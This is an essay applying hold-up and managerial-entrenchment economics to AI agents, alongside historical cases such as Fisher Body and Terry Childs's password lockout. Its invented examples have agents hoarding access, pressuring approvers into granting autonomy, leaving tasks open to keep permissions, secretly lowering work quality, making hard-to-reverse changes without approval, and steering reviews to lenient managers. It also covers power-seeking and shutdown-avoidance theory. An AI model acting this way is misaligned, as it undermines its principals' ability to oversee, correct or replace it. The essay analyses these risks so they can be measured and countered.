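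Rajan and Zingales see access as a useful tool for employers because it can encourage specialisation better than ownership can. Access gives an employee power only if she makes the right investment in skill, whereas an owner has power over an asset regardless. An AI agent with access can specialise too, by building up notes, scripts and a record of which procedures work. Its principal wants this, so the access that makes the agent more useful may also make it harder to replace.

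Suppose a hospital supplier uses an agent to schedule deliveries. The agent needs only customers' calendars but requests access to their whole mailboxes, and a busy administrator agrees. A year later, several other programs use the agent's login to reach the same mailboxes, so the supplier can no longer revoke the login without breaking those programs.

The supplier's loss doesn't appear on any invoice, but the supplier could start to estimate it by comparing the permissions the agent holds with those its tasks have used. It could then estimate the harm from the unused permissions by multiplying the probability of a leak by the damage. Suspending the agent's login for a day would show how much other work has come to depend on it. Access entrenches an agent most when nobody else has it, so the agent has much less power if a second agent or an employee holds the same permissions and can read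 the same notes.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is the freedom to act without prior approval, interruption or shutdown. It protects an agent's other gains, because an agent that nobody can interrupt can keep them.

In another invented example, a wholesaler's payments agent needs a manager's approval for each payment above $500. It sends its requests in large batches late in the day, when suppliers are already waiting. The manager gets tired of this and raises the limit to $20,000, so 1,000 payments a month no longer need approval.

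The wholesaler loses by this only if the approvals saved more than they cost. If each check costs $6 of the manager's time, dropping the checks on 1,000 payments saves $6,000 a month. If one payment in 200 is a mistake that the manager would have caught, at an average cost of $2,000, the five mistakes cost $10,000 and the wholesaler is $4,000 worse off. If only one in 500 is such a mistake, the mistakes cost $4,000 and the wholesaler is $2,000 better off. In that case it would have given the same autonomy to any agent with the same record, so the agent has taken nothing.

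This calculation leaves out the value of being able to stop the agent in an emergency, an ability the wholesaler might never need. A drill that records how long staff take to halt the agent and make the payments themselves would help to measure that value. Autonomy entrenches the agent partly because people who stop approving payments also stop learning how to make them. They collect less evidence about the agent's mistakes as well, so they have less reason to look for a replacement.

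### The administrator who kept the passwords

In July 2008, Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the City of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the network he had built for the city's departments. The California Court of Appeal describes in detail what led to his refusal in *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013).

Other engineers could administer the network at first, but from the spring of 2007 only Childs could. His manager, Herbert Tong, knew this was dangerous but chose not to confront him, fearing Childs would retaliate by working less. Childs arranged the main devices so that a power failure would erase their settings, and he disabled the usual ways of recovering a password. When the department announced possible layoffs, he told a colleague, "I have the keys to the kingdom." He later said this was a joke about his skill.

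On July 9, the city told Childs it was reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work, and said the managers were not qualified to have the real ones. The police arrested him on July 12. He gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, on July 21.

The court's account of the facts records no demand for money. Childs came closest to an explicit threat in 2006, when he said he would take stress leave if the department gave any of the network's installation to outside contractors. At the July 9 meeting he simply refused. After his arrest he offered to give the passwords only to the mayor, according to the trade magazine CIO.

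His motive remains disputed. Prosecutors argued that he saw sole access as job security. Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. Jason Chilton, a juror and network engineer, said in IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror* that he thought Childs had assumed the city would find it couldn't get in and would ask him back. After the verdict, the prosecutor told ABC7 News that he could not say what had been in Childs's mind.

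The network kept running throughout the twelve days, and CIO found that the city had exaggerated the danger to services such as email. But the city could not add departments, change settings or appoint another administrator. It spent $646,000 on consultants to evaluate the network and $220,000 in staff time to regain control. An expert estimated that rebuilding the settings from scratch would have cost $300,000. The trial court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million.

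Well before the lockout, Childs had gained the freedom to run the network as he saw fit. He kept it for more than a year because his manager thought challenging him would cause too much trouble. His skill mattered, but his leverage in July came from being the only person with access. Once the city had the passwords, several engineers took over the work together. An AI agent could gain a similar position without hiding anything if a company gave it sole control of a system and nobody kept a second set of credentials.

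### Why an AI might value these things

Childs had a career and professional pride to protect. An AI agent may have neither, but Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced system would not need them to resist being switched off or to seek resources. A robot built only to win at chess wins fewer games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it search for better moves, so it has a reason to acquire some. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, and Omohundro expected such tendencies to appear unless designers deliberately countered them. On this view, an agent would seek resources, access and autonomy as means to other ends, whereas a manager enjoys thick carpets for their own sake.

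Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. They prove that, in certain environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals.

Suppose an agent can choose shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. If it values no two outcomes equally, there are 24 ways to rank the four, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. The agent therefore does better by avoiding shutdown under three-quarters of its possible goals, even though none of those goals includes survival.

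The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Its goal is a reward attached to those states, which it pursues perfectly. The larger set of options must also contain something equivalent to the smaller set, as a set of three outcomes contains a copy of a set of one. Some results apply only to agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement that the agent pursue its goal perfectly, but they still counted across a system's possible settings.

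The main objection is that counting possible goals does not show which goals training produces. Developers select for systems that do what people ask, rather than drawing a goal at random from the 24. If this works, the result may well be one of the six goals in which shutdown is best. A system might also lack the kind of stable goal the theorems describe and instead follow habits that happened to score well in training.

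This objection convinces me that we can't conclude an AI agent will probably seek power merely because most possible goals would favour it. The concern remains, because developers cannot yet confirm which goals they have given their systems. We can use the argument to predict what a system with unintended long-term goals would probably want, but we need experiments to find out whether actual systems have such goals.

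An agent's time horizon matters especially for hold-up. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task may want more computing power today, but it gains nothing from being hard to replace next year. It would have a reason to entrench itself only if its aims extended beyond the task, or if training happened to reward behaviour with that effect.

### Why payment in kind wastes value

When publisher B forces down the rate for the printing press, B gains exactly what the press's owner, A, loses. But if an agent takes its share in something other than money, the principal may lose much more than the agent gains, even if nobody changes their investment plans.

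Suppose an agent holds a login to a company's full customer database, which saves it a few seconds on a monthly report. The login creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. A narrower tool that supplied only the report's figures would save the agent as much time and cost the company $300 a year, so $4,700 of the expected loss benefits nobody.

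This comparison uses the cheapest way to leave the agent equally well placed to pursue its aims, rather than a dollar value for what the agent gains, which would mean little for a system that cannot spend money. For a human manager, the comparison is usually with cash. If he would accept a $4,000 bonus in place of a $10,000 office refurbishment, the refurbishment wastes $6,000. Jensen and Meckling's model similarly depends on the assumption that managers cannot turn their perks into cash at a constant rate.

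Payment in kind can be efficient. Jensen and Meckling note that some perks are worth more to a manager than they cost the firm, and a sensible pay package would include these. Likewise, an agent might benefit from using processors that would otherwise sit idle overnight, at almost no cost to its principal. Waste arises when the agent takes whatever it can get and has no reason to prefer the form that costs its principal least. The company and the agent could both be better off if the agent gave up the database login in exchange for the narrower tool and a few idle processors, but someone would first have to notice the login and propose the exchange.

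## Can hold-up happen if nobody renegotiates?

The agent with the customer database login did not have to bargain for it. The company granted the login at some point and never reviewed it. If hold-up required an explicit demand, this case could not count as hold-up, however much the company lost.

Benjamin Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, uses a wider definition. Hold-up happens when one party takes advantage of its partner's specific investments, and of gaps in the contract, to appropriate quasi-rents, even if it breaks no written term. On this view, an agent can hold up its principal without anyone asking for new terms. It does so if it gains from a loss that she would have refused at the outset but now accepts because changing agents would leave her even worse off.

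Surplus could move in this way by at least six routes. The AI examples below are invented unless they name a company.

### Exploiting the terms as written

The most famous candidate is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 GM bought 60 per cent of Fisher and agreed to buy its closed bodies, the kind with a roof and windows, from Fisher for ten years. This commitment protected Fisher, which had to build plants that would be worth less to any other customer. To protect GM, the agreement set the price at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 per cent. The 17.6 per cent was presumably meant to cover Fisher's capital and overheads.

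Such a formula rewards a supplier for spending on labour and transport, but not for building plants. GM assembled Buicks in Flint, Michigan, and Fisher made the bodies 57 miles away in Detroit. Suppose a body cost Fisher $100 in labour and materials, and getting it to Flint cost another $5. A new plant in Flint would save the $5 but cost Fisher $3 a body in capital. (Only the 17.6 per cent and the 57 miles are real.)

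| Per body | Made in Detroit | Made in Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's variable cost | $105.00 | $100.00 |
| Price to GM | $123.48 | $117.60 |
| Cost of the new plant to Fisher | None | $3.00 |
| Left for Fisher | $18.48 | $14.60 |

If Fisher stayed in Detroit, it would make $3.88 more on each body and GM would pay $5.88 more. The other $2 would be waste. Fisher wouldn't need to demand anything, because it could carry on as before.

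Klein argues that something like this happened. In his account, the contract worked well until 1924 because Fisher stood to lose more in future business than it could gain by exploiting the formula. He calls the conditions under which this holds the "self-enforcing range" of a contract. Then GM's output rose by 42 per cent in 1925 and 48 per cent in 1926, while closed bodies went from 43 to 72 per cent of industry sales in two years. Fisher's possible gain came to exceed the business it stood to lose, so Fisher refused to build in Flint. Klein says a court would probably not have let Fisher put a plant in Alaska to run up transport charges, but would not have second-guessed a decision to stay in Detroit.

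The same issue of the journal carried three rebuttals. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) lists nine plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925, each close to a GM factory. He accepts that the firms disagreed about Flint, but points out that Fisher supplied other carmakers from Detroit and had its own reasons to stay there. GM's president, Alfred Sloan, later testified that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in new plants, which Coase reads as a dispute over who should pay for them. Coase also thinks it "ludicrous" that the Fisher brothers would have cheated GM while holding senior posts there. Lawrence Fisher, for example, became head of Cadillac in 1925.

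Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 mainly because it feared losing the brothers' expertise and had trouble financing new plants. In his view, the hold-up came after the brothers became employees. In 1933 and 1934 they threatened to leave unless GM gave them options on 200,000 of its shares, and they got options on 100,000. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, find trust rather than opportunism before the merger, and deny that Fisher's production methods were specific to GM.

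Klein has answers to some of this. Most of the plants on Coase's list opened before the relationship broke down in 1925. The brothers owned about 20 per cent of Fisher but less than 2 per cent of GM, so they still gained when a dollar moved from GM to Fisher.

But Klein's own account has changed. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, said that Fisher held GM up by using too much labour and refusing to build next to GM's factories. Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, and Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, treat the refusal to build as only the threat. They place the hold-up itself in 1922, when GM agreed to pay for half of the new investment and Fisher went on charging the full 17.6 per cent. Klein had earlier said that the contract worked during a period that includes 1922. In 2000 he also treated the 1926 purchase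 as GM's payoff to Fisher, but by 2009 he thought its terms gave Fisher nothing further for the hold-up.

According to *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), a blog post, Coase essentially accused Klein of making up the story to fit the theory. *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?* (Goldberg, 2008) argues that the contract was not legally enforceable because Fisher had not really promised anything in return. If so, it is less clear that a court would have held GM to its exact terms.

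Coase, Freeland and Klein agree that Fisher resisted the Flint plant and that the purchase ended the dispute. The evidence doesn't establish that Fisher resisted in order to exploit GM's dependence. In Klein's latest account, the surplus moved through a renegotiation that left the price formula unchanged. The case shows how a supplier could profit from terms as written, but it is weak evidence that Fisher did.

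An AI agent could exploit a permission rule in the same way. Suppose a company lets its agent keep access to a system for as long as it has an open task there. The agent leaves small tasks unfinished, so its access never lapses. It breaks no rule, and software may enforce the letter of a rule more strictly than any court, since a judge would have rejected the plant in Alaska. The company could rewrite the rule, so the agent keeps its gain only if nobody notices or if changing the rule would disrupt work that now relies on the agent. Only the second case is hold-up, because an agent that goes unnoticed could do the same to a company that had made no sunk investment.

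### Lowering quality without saying so

In Klein and colleagues' example, a press owner who invents a breakdown still has to ask for more money. An owner who neglects the press doesn't have to ask, because the publisher pays the same rate for worse service. The owner can profit this way when the contract can't specify quality fully, proving a breach would cost more than it is worth, and the customer would find it expensive to go elsewhere.

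Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, give another reason why quality might fall. They separate "perfunctory" performance, which meets the letter of a contract and can be enforced in court, from "consummate" performance, which meets its spirit and can't be. For example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer supplied the food, but not whether the cake was good. In their model, people willingly do the job well if they feel fairly treated. If they feel short-changed, they hold something back, as workers do when they work to rule. Hart and Moore call this "shading".

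Suppose a host and a caterer agree, six months before a wedding, that the price will be between $9,000 and $10,000, and it turns out to be $9,400. Hart and Moore assume that each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allowed, so the caterer feels $600 worse off and the host $400 worse off. Each then shades in proportion to the grievance. If the proportion is one half, the caterer cuts corners that cost the host $300, and the host makes difficulties that cost the caterer $200. The total loss would be $500 at any price in the range, because the two grievances always add up to $1,000. With a fixed price, neither side would feel aggrieved, so neither would shade.

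Hart and Moore called their behavioural assumptions strong and acknowledged that no single experiment supported exactly what they assumed. Later laboratory experiments found more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. But shading alone doesn't let a party take surplus. In the model, good work costs the caterer no more than bad work, so a poor cake saves her nothing and only relieves her feelings. The host loses $300 that nobody receives. The model also doesn't require the host to have made any specific investment, because a week before the wedding it is too late to find someone else.

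An AI agent could lower the quality of its work without feeling any resentment. Suppose a law firm gives its document-review agent a fixed allowance of computing power each month. The agent reads contracts less closely, misses some clauses, and uses the computing power it saves to build an index that speeds up its own later work. The partners learn about the missed clauses months afterwards, when switching to another agent would mean rebuilding the firm's whole filing system, so they keep the agent and accept the lower quality. The agent keeps the resources it gained because the firm has already invested in a filing system that depends on it.

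In a more troubling version, the agent's work gets worse whenever the firm cuts its computing allowance, by more than the cut can explain, and recovers when the firm restores the allowance. Nobody makes a demand, but the partners soon learn not to economise. They could check whether the work really needs the computing power by making the same cut to a fresh copy of the agent in an office that doesn't yet depend on it. If quality falls just as far there, it probably does.

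### Acting first

Someone who expects a refusal may do better not to ask. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads, did this for decades. He would ask the state legislature for a fraction of a project's real cost, start building, and then come back for the rest. The legislators could either pay or explain to voters why they had spent public money on an unfinished road. They still had the formal right to refuse, but refusing had become much harder.

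Fisher's refusal to leave Detroit was somewhat similar. GM wanted a change that only Fisher could make, so delay favoured Fisher, which went on shipping bodies at the contract price while the two companies argued.

An agent can hold up its principal without renegotiating whenever it can act without approval and the action would be expensive to undo. Suppose a retailer's agent moves the order records to a new database that suits the way the agent works but not the retailer's other software. The move will cost the retailer an extra $20,000 over the next few years, so it would have refused if asked. But moving everything back would cost $35,000, so the retailer accepts the new database, and would have accepted any change that cost it less than $35,000. A principal who always reversed such changes, even at a loss, might discourage them, but only if the agent's behaviour responded to having its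 work undone.

Whether this is hold-up depends on why the move is so hard to reverse. If reversing it is expensive because the retailer has spent years fitting its stock control and accounts around this agent, the agent is benefiting from an investment the retailer had already sunk. If the expense comes entirely from the agent's own action, the case is closer to an employee spending the firm's money without permission, because the retailer would have suffered the same loss on the agent's first day. But the unauthorised move can then become the sunk investment that protects the agent's next move, just as the first mile of road helped Moses get the second.

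### Concessions that nobody asked for

A principal can also give way before anyone asks. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", under which people adjust their conduct to how they expect others to respond. A minister may drop a bill because she is sure that parliament would reject it. Parliament has then influenced her without voting or saying anything, so an observer who looked only for orders and requests would miss the influence.

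Charles Lindblom applied the idea to business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments need companies to invest and hire, but they generally can't order them to. Officials therefore offer tax relief and go easy on regulation, often before any company complains. Lindblom later stressed in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that companies don't have to conspire, or even want to punish anyone, for this to happen. A company may postpone a factory only because a new tax would make it unprofitable, but the jobs are still lost, and officials remember that.

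Companies also spend heavily on lobbying, so anticipation evidently doesn't get them everything they want, and governments regularly pass laws that business opposes. Lindblom's argument is best taken as an account of one source of business influence, not a measure of its size.

Terry Childs's manager in San Francisco likewise gave way, leaving Childs in sole control of the network because he feared how Childs would react.

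Hold-up can happen without renegotiation only if the principal depends on the agent and believes that refusing it something would make matters worse. The belief need not be correct. Suppose a hospital's IT manager wants to take away an agent's administrator rights. The last time somebody restricted the agent, the overnight reports failed, so she leaves the rights in place.

The reports may have failed because the agent needs those rights to produce them. In that case the manager would have given them to any agent that did the job, and this one has taken nothing. Or a fault somewhere else may have caused the failure. Then the hospital is bearing a risk for no reason, but because of the manager's mistake, which she could correct by trying the restriction again. The concession depends on how the agent behaves only if the agent tends to do worse work for people who restrict it, beyond what the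 restriction itself explains. That would be hold-up even if the agent never planned anything, since the manager gives up something of value because the hospital can't easily do without the agent.

These explanations look the same to the manager, which makes anticipated concessions the hardest of the six routes to study. Evidence that people give AI systems more authority as they come to rely on them would not be enough to show which explanation applies.

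### When further support is the best choice left

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that loss-making firms in socialist economies seldom closed, because the state gave them more money when they ran out. He called this the "soft budget constraint" because firms could exceed the limit on their spending. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, dates the idea to 1976 and disagrees with those who apply it only to the rescue of socialist firms. Another article, also titled *The Soft Budget Constraint*, extends the definition to rescues by a firm's creditors.

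Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a lender interested only in profit can end up in the same position. The following figures are invented, but the reasoning is theirs. A bank lends $10 million to each of several projects but cannot tell the good ones from the bad. A good project finishes within a year and repays the loan with a profit. A bad project has repaid nothing after a year, but with another $10 million it would finish and repay $14 million.

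If the bank had known a project was bad, it would never have financed it, because a bad project costs $20 million and returns $14 million. After a year, though, the first $10 million is gone whatever the bank does. Another $10 million now brings in $14 million, so the bank makes $4 million more by continuing than by stopping. This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, because the bank rightly ignores the money it has already lost.

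But a manager who enjoys running a project whether or not it pays will apply for the first loan knowing that the second will follow. The bank would do better if it could commit to stopping after a year, because managers with bad projects would then not apply. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that dividing credit among several lenders can help. If the second loan has to come from a different bank, the first bank has less reason to monitor the project closely, since it would share the benefit of doing so. With less monitoring, the project is worth less to rescue, so no bank rescues it.

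Delphi, a parts maker once owned by General Motors (GM), ran a steering business solely for GM's use and entered bankruptcy in October 2005. According to *GM vs. TCE* (2009), a blog post on the theory of the firm, Delphi used GM's dependence to secure roughly $450 million to keep operating, and GM then announced plans to buy the steering business. The post suggests that this sounds like the classic hold-up problem. But GM had to agree to provide the money, so this is not a pure example of surplus moving under unchanged terms. It does illustrate how a failing supplier can have leverage because its failure would harm its customer.

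In the AI version, an insurer might spend $2 million fitting its claims department around an agent that then settles too few claims to be worth using. With access to medical records and another $500,000 of computing power, the agent would save the insurer $900,000. The insurer agrees to provide both, because it will be $400,000 better off than if it gave up. Had it known at the start that it would spend $2.5 million to save $900,000, it would not have bought the agent.

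So far the insurer has made a bad investment, but nobody has held it up. The agent receives more resources and access, but so would any agent that needed them to do the job. The case becomes hold-up if the agent gave a low estimate at the start because it expected the insurer to have no good alternative later. An agent without that foresight could have the same effect if its training had rewarded low estimates for getting projects approved. Whether that is also hold-up depends on whether hold-up requires intent, a question that affects several of the routes.

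### Changing the defaults

Hydari and Muzaffar describe a way to take surplus in the market for AI itself. Their "orchestrator" is a general-purpose agent and the company that provides it. The agent receives a user's request and chooses other firms' software to carry it out. A specialist in tax or contract law that has tailored its product to one orchestrator depends on those choices. The provider can change which tool the agent uses by default, alter how it ranks tools, tighten the eligibility rules, or bundle in a competing tool of its own.

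Even a revenue-sharing contract offers limited protection, because the provider can reduce traffic without changing the percentage. Suppose a tax specialist keeps 70 per cent of a $10 fee on 100,000 requests a year, or $700,000. If the provider sends 40 per cent of those requests elsewhere, the specialist's income falls to $420,000, even though it still gets the 70 per cent it negotiated. Refund rules and the method for deciding which tool earned a sale can have a similar effect.

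Many of these relationships have no negotiated contract to change. The specialist connects through a public standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents use outside tools and data. The standard makes connecting easier but doesn't oblige a provider to send anyone business. A provider can also watch which tools its users rely on and build its own versions, although contracts with large customers often restrict what it may do with their data.

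The evidence that providers do this is weaker than the argument. Hydari and Muzaffar cite OpenAI's plugin programme. The software company Wolfram was a featured partner in 2023, and OpenAI later discontinued the programme on its own authority. This shows that a provider can change the arrangements without its partners' consent, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so to take surplus from them, since companies often close products that have not worked out.

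In these cases the company takes the surplus, but an agent could also make routing choices that serve its own aims, even inside a single organisation. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent decides which of four managers reviews each of its proposals, and over time it sends most of them to the manager who approves fastest. The agent has gained autonomy, even though the approval rule hasn't changed and a human still signs every proposal.

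To take surplus without renegotiating, the agent needs only to control a choice that nobody else is checking. Organisations may make this more likely by writing their own rules, such as policies on refunds or exceptions, into prompts scattered across departments. They then have trouble listing the rules, testing them or saying who is responsible for them, a burden Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt". The manufacturer might therefore not notice that the routing had changed. If it did notice, it might not be able to give a replacement the same instructions, because nobody would know what they all were. This difficulty in replacing the agent makes the situation hold-up rather than simple inattention.

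### Does the agent have to intend it?

Oliver Williamson described opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes lying and subtler kinds of deceit. Klein thinks this is misleading. He argues that hold-up requires only that circumstances change in a way the contract doesn't cover, and that one side's reputation is not valuable enough to stop it from taking advantage. GM and Fisher were both experienced firms, and neither had to fool the other. But Klein still assumes that firms calculate what they would gain and what they might lose.

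An agent doesn't always need to calculate either. Under most of the six routes, a habit picked up in training would move the surplus just as well as a plan. An agent that has learned to leave tasks open doesn't have to know that this preserves its access. When a principal makes a concession in advance, only she needs foresight. The agent's foresight matters most when it gives something up now to gain later, as Moses did when he asked for less than he needed. It also matters when an agent decides which actions to take first by how hard they will be to undo.

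In a harder case, the agents learn nothing. Suppose 100 companies each use one AI agent. Fifty of the agents are easy to remove, and the other fifty are hard to remove because they happen to store their notes in formats that no other system can read. They are otherwise identical. Each year the companies replace 30 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones. After five years about 8 of the easy agents and about 39 of the hard ones remain, so more than four-fifths of the survivors are hard to remove, though none of them did anything to cause this. If developers then copy the designs that have lasted longest, the next generation will be even harder to remove.

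This is arguably hold-up. The companies are worse off than they would be with easily replaceable agents, because of what they have already invested. People say that a tapeworm exploits its host even though it has no intentions. If an agent ends up with access that its principal would refuse to an equally good but replaceable agent, it makes little difference to the principal whether the agent schemed for it. Requiring intent would also make the question almost impossible to settle, because researchers can observe a system's behavior much more easily than its aims.

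The opposite answer is that nobody has taken anything. Old payroll software is hard to remove, and companies put up with it for decades, but it doesn't hold them up, because its cost doesn't depend on how easily they could leave. Selection of this kind favours agents that are difficult to replace, which gives them the opportunity for hold-up, but it doesn't favour agents that use that opportunity.

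The second answer is better as far as the example goes, but selection could also produce agents that use their customers' dependence. Suppose some agents request more computing power from customers who have built a lot around them, and less from customers who have not. New customers have no reason to complain and established ones can't easily leave, so these agents stay in use, while agents that ask everyone for more lose their newer customers. The surviving agents would take more from the customers who depend on them most, which meets the definition of hold-up whatever the agents intend.

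| Route | Does the agent need foresight? | Is it hold-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the terms as written | No | Yes, if the principal would change the rule or the agent but for what it has sunk |
| Lowering quality | No | Yes, if the agent gains by it; shading out of grievance only destroys surplus |
| Acting first | Only to pick actions that are hard to undo | Yes, if earlier investment is what makes the action hard to undo |
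| Concessions in advance | No, but the principal does | Yes, if refusing would really have led the agent to do worse work |
| Continued support | Yes, unless training has rewarded low estimates | Not usually; yes, if the agent benefits from having led the principal into the position |
| Changing the defaults | No | Yes, if the party that depends on them can't easily leave |

Renegotiation is therefore a common means of hold-up, but the definition does not require it. An economist who reserves "hold-up" for an explicit change of terms would call most of these cases moral hazard. That objection is stronger when the principal could replace the agent cheaply.

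## How much can an agent take before it is replaced?

An agent can take surplus without asking only as long as its principal would rather keep the agent than replace it. The replacement threshold is the largest loss an incumbent agent can impose on its principal before replacing it becomes worthwhile. Economists have studied a similar limit for company managers, whom shareholders also find hard to watch and expensive to replace.

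### Spending shareholders' money

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) ask how a manager makes himself expensive to replace. They imagine a railway with spare cash, run by the best railwayman available. Shareholders might do better if he paid the cash out as dividends. If he spends it on the railway instead, the company owns more assets that he runs better than anyone else, so it would lose more by dismissing him.

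In their model, a manager of ability *m* chooses an investment *I*, each unit of which costs *k*. Before his pay, the firm is worth

*mB*(*I*) − *kI*,

where *B*(*I*) is the profit that the investment brings in for each unit of ability. *B* rises with *I*, but by less and less. A replacement with a lower ability, *n*, would inherit the investment and could not sell it. The firm would therefore earn (*m* − *n*)*B*(*I*) less under the replacement. The cost *kI* drops out of this gap because the firm has already spent the money by the time the board thinks about replacing anyone.

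The manager and the board then negotiate his pay, *f*, which rises with the gap but by less than the full amount. If he owns a fraction *θ* of the shares, he chooses *I* to maximise

*θ*[*mB*(*I*) − *kI*] + (1 − *θ*)*f*((*m* − *n*)*B*(*I*)).

The best level of investment for the firm is where another unit brings in exactly what it costs. At that point, the manager loses nothing on his shares by investing slightly more, and his pay rises because the gap widens. So he invests too much.

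To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose *m* is 10, *n* is 8, *k* is 1 and *B*(*I*) is 2√*I*. The manager owns 20 per cent of the shares and negotiates pay equal to half the gap.

| | Best investment for the firm | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 196 |
| Firm's value before his pay | 100 | 84 |
| Gap between him and a replacement | 40 | 56 |
| His pay | 20 | 28 |
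| Left for all shareholders | 80 | 56 |

The firm loses 16 in value so that the manager can earn another 8. With only 10 per cent of the shares, he would invest 361 and the firm's value would fall to 19. Shleifer and Vishny stress that the waste can be enormous even when the manager's extra pay is small compared with the firm. An AI agent owns no shares, so *θ* is zero and the formula sets no limit on its investment. Any limit has to come from the principal or from training.

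This reverses the usual hold-up result. The owner of the printing press invested too little because the owner's own money was at risk and the publisher could take the return. Here the manager chooses the investment, shareholders pay for it, and the manager collects part of the return. Both problems could arise with the same AI agent. A company that fears dependence may invest too little in adopting the agent, and once adopted, the agent may put too much of the company's money into work that only it can carry on.

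The investment protects the manager only if a successor can't easily undo it. Hiring extra staff does little for him, since the next manager can dismiss them, but a specialised plant protects him well because a successor could sell it only at a heavy loss. Shleifer and Vishny apply the idea to anyone who values a job, such as a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow. Personal promises also protect a manager. Shleifer and Vishny report that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films for Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

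They use such promises to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have hurt shareholders. A fired executive takes his relationships with him, but when an executive dies, the company keeps many of those relationships and no longer has to pay him. Similarly, what a company loses by replacing an AI agent depends on whether the agent's notes stay in the company's own storage or disappear with the vendor's account.

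There is some evidence that AI systems make choices that tie users down. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether coding models pick software from their own provider's range, and whether the choice carries over into later files that did not depend on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, chose from Google's range for the first file in 75.6 per cent of cases, and kept to it in later files 90.3 per cent of the time. Four of the five models that the study could compare kept to their provider's range significantly more than unaffiliated models that had started with the same range. The provider benefits, so the agent isn't entrenching itself, but the customer pays for the commitment, just as shareholders do when managers entrench themselves.

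Shleifer and Vishny concede that they could hardly disprove a simpler explanation, that managers pursue these projects because they enjoy them. Their model also assumes that the manager negotiates with the board. It counts pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates as part of the manager's pay, but not embezzlement or waste that the board fails to recognise. The model therefore explains how the threshold for replacement becomes high, but not what happens when the manager takes without negotiating.

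### Setting one's own pay

In *Executive Pay, Hidden Compensation and Managerial Entrenchment*, Kuhnen and Zwiebel (2010) assume that the manager has captured the board and sets his own pay, limited only by the shareholders' power to remove him at a cost *s*. In each of two periods he announces a salary, and the shareholders decide whether to keep him. If they keep him, he takes hidden pay such as perks and pet projects. The shareholders then see the firm's results and revise their opinion of his ability.

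Let *μ* be how much more the shareholders expect him to earn for the firm than an average replacement would. In the last period every manager takes as much hidden pay as he can, so hidden pay doesn't affect the choice between them. The shareholders will put up with a salary of up to

*c* = *μ* + *s*.

A manager can ask for up to *μ* + *s* without being replaced, and no one has to agree to the figure. If he announced a salary of a billion dollars, he would lose his job at once. This limit leaves out a refinement in which high pay itself makes shareholders more willing to act.

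Hidden pay carries a delayed penalty. The firm's result in a period is

*r* = *a* − *c* − *x* + luck,

where *a* is the manager's true ability and *x* is his hidden pay. Shareholders can see *r* and *c* but not *x*. If he takes a dollar more than they expected, the result is a dollar worse, and they put part of the shortfall down to low ability and the rest to bad luck. The share they put down to ability is

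*w* = *γ*² ÷ (*γ*² + *δ*²),

where *γ*² measures how unsure they are about his ability and *δ*² measures how much luck affects results. If luck varies three times as much as ability, *w* is a quarter. The extra dollar then lowers their estimate of him by 25 cents, and the salary he can pay himself next time by the same amount if he keeps his job. It also slightly raises the chance that he loses it.

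He stops when another hidden dollar is worth *w* × (*hL* + *k*) to him, where *h* is the rise in his chance of dismissal for each dollar off the estimate, *L* is what he would lose if dismissed, and *k* is his chance of keeping the job. If *w* is 0.25, *hL* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.9, he keeps spending the firm's money until the last dollar is worth only about 28 cents to him.

On average, shareholders correctly anticipate hidden pay, so they offer a lower salary to a manager whom they expect to take more of it than a replacement would. But if a replacement would take just as much, the incumbent gives up no salary. Kuhnen and Zwiebel suggest that this is one reason executive pay has risen. As hiding pay becomes easier for all managers, the alternative to any one of them gets worse, and he can take more salary and more hidden pay.

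### What chief executives took

Kuhnen and Zwiebel tested the model on 1,724 companies and 2,383 chief executives between 1993 and 2005. They counted salary and bonus as visible pay, and stock options, restricted shares and other benefits as hidden pay. The model predicts that noisy results increase hidden pay more than visible pay, because noise makes extra spending harder to detect. It also predicts that protection from removal increases visible pay.

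Both predictions held. In industries where profits were one standard deviation noisier, executives received about $440,000 more in hidden pay, compared with an average of $2.79 million. The noise had no detectable effect on visible pay. At companies whose rules gave managers one standard deviation more protection from shareholders, visible pay was about $150,000 higher, roughly a tenth of the average.

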